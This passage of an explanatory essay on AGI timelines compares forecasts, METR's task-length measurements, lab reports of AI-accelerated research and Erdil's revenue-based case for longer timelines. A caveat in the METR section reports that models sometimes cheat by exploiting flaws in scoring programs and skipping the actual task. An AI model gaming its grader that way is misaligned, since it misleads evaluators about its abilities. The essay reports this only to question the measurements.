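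Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If the last advance of a given size was *a* years ago, the chance of another within *T* years is *T*/(*a* + *T*), which is almost the same as Laplace's rule. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for a comparable advance is nine years, with a 25 percent chance within three. For an advance comparable to deep learning, the median is sixteen years, with a 25 percent chance within a little over five. He concludes that needing a new paradigm is no reason to treat AGI as remote.

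He is right that "language models aren't enough" doesn't by itself imply that AGI is decades away. But Lindy's Law forecasts the next advance of a given size, which might not be the one that leads to AGI. Suppose AGI needs *k* advances as large as deep learning, one after another. If they all arrive at the same unknown average rate, and Lindy's Law describes the wait for the next one, the chance that all of them arrive within *T* years is (*T*/(16 + *T*))^*k*.

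| Advances needed | By 2036 | By 2046 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 56% | 2042 |
| 2 | 15% | 31% | 2065 |
| 3 | 6% | 17% | 2088 |
| 5 | 1% | 5% | 2134 |

The row for three advances is quite close to Benson-Tilsen's forecast of 3 to 10 percent in the first 10 to 15 years, about 20 percent by 2045 and a median around 2075. The match is partly luck, since he didn't calculate his figures this way, though he did suggest building a model from Erlang distributions, which describe the wait for several events in a row. Still, the match suggests that much of the disagreement between him and Alexander is about whether AGI needs one large idea or roughly three. Requiring more ideas also reduces the chance of AGI in the next ten years much more than the chance of AGI this century.

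Lindy's Law is itself unreliable. Alexander's list has no landmarks between the multi-layer perceptron (an early neural network with several layers) in 1967 and deep learning in 2010. Someone who applied the law in 2009 would have expected to wait another 42 years for the next landmark, but it came a year later. The list also reflects what people now consider important. Someone who dated deep learning to the 1980s, when researchers developed its main training method, would expect a longer wait for the next landmark.

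Alexander thinks the true wait is likely to be shorter than the rule implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate and AIs will soon help them. Benson-Tilsen doubts that more researchers or help from AIs will increase the supply of original ideas by nearly as much. In his example, one kind of work takes 50 percent of a process's time and two others take 25 percent each. If AI cuts the largest part from 50 percent of the original time to 1 percent, the process runs almost twice as fast. Cutting it further to 0.1 percent has almost no effect, because the other two parts still take as long as before. Similarly, if AI speeds up programming but not the search for new ideas, that search will soon limit how fast research can go.

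They also disagree about what would happen if language models stopped improving. Alexander expects a few months of confusion while the leading companies try out proposals they already have, after which progress would continue from where it had stopped. He argues that the companies could use a new approach quickly because they now have the computing power, whereas they spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up. His argument assumes that one of the proposals works, and Benson-Tilsen usually answers such optimism by saying that a bridge doesn't stay up just because nobody can see a reason why it should fall.

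*Foom & Doom 1* combines Deutsch's hope for a simple answer with Alexander's sense of urgency. It argues that intelligence has a fairly simple, undiscovered core that would form a future paradigm, and that the human brain proves such a core exists. It also argues that most language model researchers greatly underestimate what real AGI could do. If the core is simple, someone could find it at almost any time, and steady progress in language models would give little warning. The timeline could therefore be short or long even if AGI depends on a single missing idea.

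### What AI's results in mathematics suggest

Mathematics is a good place to look for new ideas from AI because people can check the answers. This year, Levent Alpöge found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with the help of an AI model. Mathematicians had been trying to settle the conjecture since 1939, so the solution was unlikely to be in the model's training data.

The worry that a solution already existed is more serious for the Paul Erdős problems that AI models have solved. Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and some listed as open already have solutions in papers that few people have read. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved several of them, but the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Finding them was useful, but it didn't test originality. Many later solutions may well be original, but each needs a literature search before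 anyone can count it as new.

A solution can be completely original without containing a new concept. The Jacobian conjecture, for example, already specifies what a counterexample would be, and existing concepts plus a very good search through an enormous space of possibilities might be enough to find one. Benson-Tilsen expects AI to do very impressive things on problems like this, where the concepts are already available, but to have much more trouble inventing concepts and then using those to invent others.

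Deutsch could make a similar reply. A counterexample shows that a conjecture is false, but it may not explain why. It is also unclear how much of the thinking was Alpöge's.

Neither of them has to give up his view, but the result should count a little against it. Suppose a forecaster thought it equally likely that AGI does or doesn't need new ideas about intelligence, and that a result like this one was twice as likely if it doesn't. The forecaster should then lower the chance that AGI needs new ideas from one half to one third. A series of such results would lower it further, but by less than if they were independent, because they may all depend on the same ability.

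Some people reject the distinction between a new concept and a new combination of old ones. A reader told Benson-Tilsen that creativity is mostly combination, and that clever people have better building blocks and search through them more efficiently. If so, AI that keeps getting better at search will eventually be creative too. Benson-Tilsen thinks the differences between clever and ordinary adults reveal little about intelligence, since nearly all children already do the hardest part when they build a picture of the world.

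New concepts are easy to produce if they don't have to be good. Benson-Tilsen notes that a short program could print definitions endlessly by pairing properties at random, and that a few would probably be useful. But he would have been impressed if a language model had been the first to think of one of the standard notions of curvature, which became central to geometry.

### Which results could settle it

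Deutsch has accepted one test in public. At the Berlin event, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked whether a future model could convince him by working out a theory of quantum gravity and explaining why it chose that problem and how it solved it, and Deutsch said it could. Physicists have looked for such a theory for about a century, and by the time an AI passed this test, AGI would already exist on almost any definition, so the test would give forecasters very little advance warning.

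If someone worked out how people create explanations and used the theory to write a fairly short program that did the same, with little data and modest computing power, even people who expect language models to become AGI would have to admit that he was right about what was missing. He would be wrong if companies built AGI by continuing to train networks on text and rewards, whatever philosophers learned about it afterwards.

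Benson-Tilsen is reluctant to name a single test. He argues that developers train AI on tasks that are short and easy to score, and that any test precise enough for a bet will probably be one of those tasks. This is a fair point, but it makes his view hard to refute. Pressed by readers, he has described several results that would surprise him:

- AIs producing new concepts as good as a human scientist's, and as often, in a field that needs them.
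- An AI with no access to human mathematics reinventing most of the definitions that mathematicians use.
- An AI matching modern models on language tasks after training on a thousandth as much human text, as long as it hadn't learned from a larger model.

He would be more worried by the first than by the third, which he doesn't think would necessarily mean that AGI was close. His view has also changed slightly. He now finds it plausible that AI will form some new concepts in a limited way, but large numbers of concepts as useful as those people invent would still surprise him. A reader proposed a more practical threshold, a concept from a language model that a tenth of the people in some field use or that appears in a widely cited paper. Benson-Tilsen roughly agreed that his view counts against this happening within three years, apart from marginal cases where a model only helped.

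Observable evidence could also count against the prediction that AGI will arrive soon. If language models stopped improving despite much more computing power, the case for reaching AGI without new ideas would be much weaker. Alexander would still have his second argument, that companies would find a replacement within months. Several years of well-funded searching without one would count heavily against that too, and would make a sequence of missing ideas look much more likely.

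## What is the case for short timelines?

Language models have not stopped improving, and people who expect AGI soon rely mainly on two arguments about where this will lead. One extends a trend:

1. The length of the tasks AI can complete has doubled every few months for several years.
2. It will keep doubling at about the same rate.
3. An AI that can complete long enough tasks of this kind will be AGI, or close to it.

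The other is about feedback:

1. AI already speeds up AI research.
2. As AI improves, the speed-up grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of further progress.
3. Research of this kind will lead to AGI.

Someone can accept the trend argument and doubt the feedback argument. If both are right, AGI will arrive sooner than the trend alone suggests.

### How METR measures ability

METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, proposed the usual measure of how long a task AI can complete in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 percent time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models usually finish them several times faster than people do.

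METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays experts in software, machine learning and computer security to complete each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes people a time *t* and the model's horizon is *h*, the chance of success has roughly the form

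*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50 percent. If *b* is 1, the model succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as *h*, and 20 percent of the time on tasks four times as long.

The table shows how the horizon has grown. The first five rows use figures that METR (2026) released in January. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, so its current values differ somewhat.

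| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

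In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The doubling time depends on where the trend starts and on the set of tasks, which METR enlarged from 170 to 228 in January.

| Trend since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
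| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The two figures for 2019 agree partly because METR used its old measurements for the earliest models in both. The later rows suggest that growth has sped up, but they rest on fewer models. The faster pace could also be temporary. Companies have recently put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, and they can't keep increasing its share of their budgets for long.

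### From two working days to a month

A working month is about 167 hours, so a model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours is 3.4 doublings short of a month. Counting from May 2026, the horizon would reach a working month in 13.5 months (June 2027) if it doubles every four months, or in almost 24 months (spring 2028) if it doubles every seven.

An employer wouldn't give a month of work to someone who fails half the time, so a higher success rate is a more useful measure. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that Mythos Preview can complete four-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. Starting from that horizon adds two doublings, which moves the dates to early 2028 and mid-2029.

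People who extrapolated this trend have recently been too cautious. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave a 20 percent chance that it would be below about 15 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. She doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally because the interval around it is so wide.

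METR's own account of its method gives several reasons for caution:

- Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for just five of those. The rest are estimates.
- Models sometimes cheat by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR's reviewers check suspicious runs and decide how to score them. With so few long tasks, a handful of these decisions could move a leading model's horizon by hours.
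- The people METR times are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day. Someone who already knew the project would often be much faster, so a "month" on this scale may be much less than a month of an experienced employee's work.
- The tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. Models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result.

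METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond software, at tasks that included driving and using a computer, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If a job includes some work on which the horizon is 100 times shorter, AI needs another 6.6 doublings before it can do the whole job, which would take 27 months at the faster rate and almost four years at the slower one.

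Successive doublings of the horizon may not be equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that those taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and some of the growth since GPT-4 required little improvement in ability. But the latest growth was all beyond this easy range. The horizon went from one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 with Opus 4.6 in a little under a year. It doubled about every three months, or every two to five months using the ends of the interval for Opus 4.6. For tasks like METR's, a doubling time of four months is therefore easier to defend than one of seven.

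### How long are the tasks AI completes at work?

AI companies have begun to publish how often their agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) succeed at real research work. From these figures, Naam calculates an 80 percent horizon of about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's trend are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam also says the gap between the calculated horizon and the trend is widening, because OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend implies.

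His conclusion depends heavily on the choice of 80 percent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two lengths of task. The last two rows of the table are roughly calculated from those rates, using the same type of curve as METR. The calculation uses a typical length of 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
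| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80 percent horizon hardly moved. OpenAI's agents learned to do many longer tasks some of the time, but did not become much more dependable on short ones. If both trends continued, the 50 percent horizon would reach a working month in mid-2029, and the 80 percent horizon around 2041. Two points are very little to base a curve on, and the 80 percent figures also extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those OpenAI reported in these two groups. Still, Naam's evidence seems to count more against AI that works without supervision than against rapid progress in general.

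The figures could be misleading in either direction. Researchers may hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Success also varies widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

METR has started to test work that is harder to score, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs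 useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and no program can check whether a research direction is promising.

### When research speeds itself up

AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments. According to the feedback argument, if a company gives more of this work to its AI, the next model arrives sooner. That model can do still more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner again. This process is called recursive self-improvement.

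Faster research doesn't guarantee that the process will keep accelerating, because improvements become harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) analyses the process with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 percent change in another. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities around it.

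Suppose 1 percent better AI increases a company's useful research by 0.8 percent, and 1 percent more research speeds up progress by 0.5 percent. Then 1 percent better AI speeds up progress by 0.4 percent (0.8 × 0.5). If each 1 percent of improvement also makes further progress 0.6 percent harder, progress slows by a net 0.2 percent. Each doubling of ability then takes 2^0.2, or about 1.15, times as long as the one before, even though AI is helping.

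Now suppose better AI adds 1.8 percent instead of 0.8. The product becomes 0.9 and the net effect +0.3, so each doubling takes only 81 percent as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into a little over five years. That is impossible, so a shortage of something the formula leaves out, such as computing power, would have to slow the process at some point. (All these elasticities are invented.)

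Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation in September suggested that the real loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves, though they seemed to be getting stronger. They also warn that AI could improve more at the tests its developers use than at other valuable work.

The speed of AI progress at one moment doesn't show whether that progress is self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that progress can be rapid without feeding on itself, and can begin to feed on itself before anyone sees an acceleration. Several companies that learn from each other's improvements can also form a self-sustaining loop together, even if none of them could alone. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the speed-up from AI grows as AI improves, and by how much.

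### What the laboratories have measured

The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, with access to staff, unreleased test results and information about training. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the researchers thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

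The doubling comes mainly from an index that combines many test scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this, and attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though with a good deal of uncertainty. On that estimate, AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

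Anthropic had defined a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, and promised to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that in August the company did not believe its models had reached this point. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra, who concluded from METR's report that they now appear to have crossed it. METR's central estimates put the total speed-up at about two times and the part due to AI a little lower. Whether the models have crossed the threshold may depend on which estimate counts, and neither is precise enough to be sure.

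Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much". Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more concrete evidence.

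The public part can also be read in other ways. METR itself notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) thinks that Anthropic's scores fit a one-time jump when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. If AI caused 80 percent of that increase, its contribution would be a factor of 1.5 instead of 1.7. Naam says much of the public acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

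OpenAI's figures are less dramatic. The Russian technology site iXBT reports more of them in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On OpenAI's internal version of an index created by Epoch AI, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is about 17 percent higher, but the two come from different measurements. OpenAI's researchers also said that the key ideas behind its latest models still came mostly from people, though one credited an agent with suggesting important ideas.

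Researchers' own estimates of their productivity are weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff thought the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence about the company as a whole. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's staff. If output is proportional to staff, a team that would accept this trade thinks agents make each person at least 1.67 times as productive. The two surveys asked different questions at different companies, but the gap between 12 and 1.67 suggests that such answers depend a lot on the question.

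A doubling at one company, even if real, doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because AI might be running out of easy research to automate. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about them several times and was not confident. Its report is newer than Cunningham and colleagues' September estimate and should raise the probability that the condition will soon hold. The older estimate is no longer strong evidence that the condition is far off.

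### The AI Futures forecasts

The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, combines both arguments to forecast three milestones:

- An automated coder is worth more to a leading AI company's coding than all its human software engineers.
- A superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world without AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

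Forecasts of short timelines have moved back and forth. In *AI 2027* (April 2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes people by the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, though their medians were somewhat later. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029. In April it moved to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In August he gave a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

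METR's report then changed the group's forecasts sharply. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Kokotajlo's 2030 median for roughly that level of AI, which Toby Ord collected for *Broad Timelines*, is therefore out of date.

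They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how productive AI makes staff, by their own account | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Keep only runs of their own model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

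Several of the methods depend on the same recent figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If METR misjudged the acceleration, or AI's part in it, several of these dates would shift together. The February date also becomes later if the group assumes that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May, because that implies slower growth than is typical of the runs the group kept.

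Even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Lifland and colleagues were right to change their minds, but the surprise is also a reason to trust the model less. They acknowledge that they wrote the update quickly and could not firmly establish why the model had been wrong.

Others who expect rapid progress are less sure about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year a little below 50 percent, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Mother Jones reports that even most people in the AI safety community think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

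How accurate *AI 2027* has been so far depends on the measure. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution to research speed is five months ahead of the scenario. The length of tasks AI can complete is well behind it. Naam says the scenario had AI completing coding tasks several months long by now, while a recent estimate for the best available models is 30 to 40 hours. For research tasks inside AI companies, he estimates that the scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100, though *AI 2027* had warned of a gap between test tasks and real ones. The result on research speed depends on redacted evidence, so it is too early to say that the scenario is on schedule.

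### What the arguments assume about philosophy

Both arguments assume that nobody needs a theory of intelligence to build AGI. The trend argument does so directly, by treating AGI as the ability to complete longer tasks of the kind AI already completes. David Deutsch would deny that having a time horizon of any length amounts to being able to create explanations. Even the AI Futures Project, in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, found it unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. The link between time horizon and ability is even less certain for work that nobody knows how to score.

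The feedback argument makes a weaker assumption. Present abilities don't have to be enough for AGI if they are enough for research that finds what is missing. If AGI needs one more idea, a million AI researchers might find it or run the experiments that lead a person to it. This is a good answer to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen if AI can speed up the search for ideas as well as the programming. Otherwise that search will limit the pace of research, as he argues.

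The evidence is still weak, but METR's tests of judgment and comments from OpenAI's researchers suggest that AI helps less with ideas than with code. A forecaster can account for the possibility that a new theory is needed. Suppose a forecaster thinks it two-thirds likely that no new theory is needed, and gives top-expert-dominating AI a 50 percent chance before 2028 in that case and a 2 percent chance otherwise. The overall chance is 34 percent, just below the bottom of the AI Futures range.

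## What is the case for long timelines?

AGI could take decades even if David Deutsch and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen are wrong that it needs new ideas about intelligence. Fast growth in young industries usually slows down. AI may be much worse at jobs than at tests, it doesn't learn from experience as employees do, and the chips and money behind its recent progress are limited. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has used arguments like these to estimate when AGI will arrive.

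### Erdil's route to 2045

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gives a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, and a 30 percent chance that it will happen within ten. He told Patel the same month that he means "literally everything" people can do remotely. He expects AI to get there eventually, and has co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work.

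He objects that people with short timelines have no suitable trend to extend. No test measures how much remote work AI can do, and the trend in labour's share of the US economy would put full automation a century or more away. In his view, people mostly extend a sense of how impressive AI is, without knowing how impressive it has to become. He prefers to use revenue:

1. Jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States, and perhaps $20 trillion worldwide. AI that did all this work might earn about as much.
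2. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, publishes its revenue every quarter. If that revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years.
3. Since early 2023, however, it had grown by a roughly constant amount, about $20 billion in annual revenue each quarter. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take centuries.
4. Erdil chooses a path in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30 percent with each doubling.

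The size of the slowdown matters a great deal. Suppose revenue has to double seven more times, and the first doubling takes a year.

| Fall in growth rate with each doubling | Years for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 30% | 26 |
| 50% (growth by a constant amount) | 127 |

Erdil writes that any allowance for a slowdown would give a multi-decade timeline, but on these figures a mild slowdown adds only a few years. His main evidence for a sharp slowdown is the internet industry. Its revenue doubled about once a year in the 1990s and has since doubled at most twice after inflation. This is only one case, but few industries have ever grown that fast for long.

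He also calculates that if present trends in chip prices continue for 20 years, $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains, on a common estimate of 10^15 calculations a second for each brain. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips had about 1/2,000 of the computing power of all human brains. But the world's supply of AI computing power has been tripling every year, and at that rate it would match all human brains by about the end of 2031. This comparison, too, supports a date in the 2040s only if growth slows.

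The comparison assumes that AI will need at least as much computing power as the people it replaces. Erdil bases this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at online research. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on work that evolution has shaped brains to do.

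The evidence on costs so far goes against Erdil. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin cites an analysis by the AI safety group Redwood Research of the tasks in METR's tests. As AI became able to complete longer tasks, its cost stayed at about 3 percent of what a person would charge. But these are mostly programming tasks, so Erdil could still be right about work that suits AI less well.

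The feedback argument for short timelines does not persuade him either. A researcher's job is messier than writing code, experiments need chips as well as ideas, and most important advances in AI software seem to work only at large scale. He gives about a 10 percent chance that software progress will become ten times as fast for several months in the next decade while the stock of chips no more than doubles. He admits that his arguments on this point are not very strong.

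### How his expectations have fared

Erdil did not expect AI research to speed up substantially until AI had automated much of the economy. The doubling in speed that METR reported at Anthropic this autumn is far short of the tenfold acceleration he considered unlikely, but if METR is right, he was wrong about which would come first.

He also wrote that he would be surprised if the AI industry's revenue kept doubling every year for eight years. So far, revenue is well ahead of that pace. Fortune reported in August that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had risen 106 percent in a year, to $96.2 billion. Annualized, that is an increase of almost $200 billion, whereas growth by the earlier constant amount would have added $80 billion.

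The companies that sell AI have grown even faster. According to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $30 billion a year later and $105 billion by August. Revenue doubled four times in about 20 months. The growth rate rose over that period, whereas on Erdil's path it would have fallen by three-quarters over four doublings.

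The surge doesn't rule out a date in the 2040s. Going from $105 billion to $20 trillion takes about 7.6 doublings. If the two companies' revenue keeps tripling each year, it will reach $20 trillion in 2031. If growth starts at that rate and then slows by 30 percent with each doubling, revenue will get there in 2047. With the same slowdown but starting from this year's even faster pace, it will get there in 2037. Erdil's estimate is still consistent with a year and a half of record growth, but only if the slowdown begins soon.

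You and Bye explain how that could happen. Revenue also jumped after ChatGPT appeared, growing more than tenfold in 2023, but it only tripled in 2024. Coding agents may have set off a similar burst at the end of 2025. That burst may already be fading a little, since the two companies' revenue nearly doubled in the first three months of 2026 and then took about four months to double again.

Revenue is also an indirect measure of automation. A commenter on a forum copy of Erdil's essay objected that Nvidia's sales measure what people spend on AI, not what work it does for them. AI companies' sales are a more direct measure, but one reply in the forum discussion *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* was that they could also reflect an investment bubble, or narrow tools that are worth paying for but won't lead to AGI. Wiblin's figures suggest that Anthropic probably charges more than twice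 what it costs to answer a customer's request, which weakens the bubble explanation but not the one about narrow tools.

In the interview with Patel, Erdil found it remarkable that models with such vast knowledge had never made even a small interesting connection between two fields. In May 2026 an OpenAI model made such a connection when it used a technique from a distant branch of mathematics to disprove a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. Erdil had also said that no model had produced an interesting new mathematical concept, and the disproof doesn't change that.

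His co-founder Tamay Besiroglu, who expected full automation about five years sooner, was more specific about what would change his mind, naming an AI that could finish a newly released video game it had never read about and OpenAI revenue of around $500 billion. He thought OpenAI had perhaps a 40 percent chance of reaching $100 billion, which would not have changed his view much.

According to Forethought, Erdil's distribution for when remote jobs will be automated has shifted earlier since 2023, but in 2026 Toby Ord was still quoting 2045 as Erdil's median. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compares forecasters who have published at least two dates for roughly that event, and everyone in it who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Erdil's 2045 median predates the evidence that led them to do so.

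It is also less firm than it looks. A month before the essay, in *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, Erdil and Barnett (March 2025) gave their medians for when economic growth would exceed 5 percent for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Erdil expects broad automation to cause explosive growth, so it is odd that he puts even 5 percent growth some 15 years after AI can do all remote work.

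### Tests and jobs

People with long timelines often say that a job is more than the tasks in it. When Patel suggested that office work consists of things like booking flights, Erdil answered that nobody's job is only to book flights, and that putting the steps of a job together is much harder than doing any one of them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) similarly criticizes GDPval, OpenAI's expensive test of realistic tasks from 44 professions, and compares such tests to searching under a streetlight.

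Wiblin describes the gap between this test and messier work. On GDPval, graders prefer a person's answer to that of Claude Fable 5, a leading model, less than 5 percent of the time, though the graders are themselves AI. When researchers give AI something closer to a whole job, it does much worse:

- In Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending-machine business, models turn $500 into about $10,000. The designers think a good human player would make over $60,000.
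- In AA-Briefcase, a test built around a month of office work with thousands of disorganised files, the best model met every requirement of a task about 3 percent of the time.
- Andon Labs put one AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm and another in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI hired two baristas and dealt with Swedish officials, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.

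New cafés often fail under human managers too, and opening this one at all was an achievement. But the trouble seems to be with the kind of decisions that are hardest to train for, because a manager may not learn for months, if ever, whether a decision was right. Results from freelancing suggest the same. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake human workers* (2026) cites findings that AI fails at more than 95 percent of remote freelance projects.

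The best reply is that AI is improving at ordinary work as well as at programming. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) had workers evaluate AI more than 17,000 times on over 3,000 text-based tasks from their own occupations. They found that AI performed well and was improving rapidly across a broad range of tasks, with little sign that it masters a few suddenly while making no progress on the rest. However, the study tested AI on tasks rather than whole jobs. Wiblin notes that nobody has a measure of whether the gap between clean and messy work is narrowing or widening, and he considers this one of the most important open questions in forecasting AI.

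Long projects may also be easier than their length suggests. Cotra wonders whether a "time horizon" is still meaningful for work that takes several weeks. People routinely divide month-long projects among several workers, which they can hardly do with a one-hour task. An AI that reliably finishes day-long pieces might finish the whole project, provided it can also plan the pieces and fit them together, which the café's manager did badly.

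Even people impressed by the test results don't assume that AI will automate jobs immediately. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would reach time horizons of years or even decades on programming tasks that are easy to check and need little originality. But it put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30 percent.

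### Learning on the job

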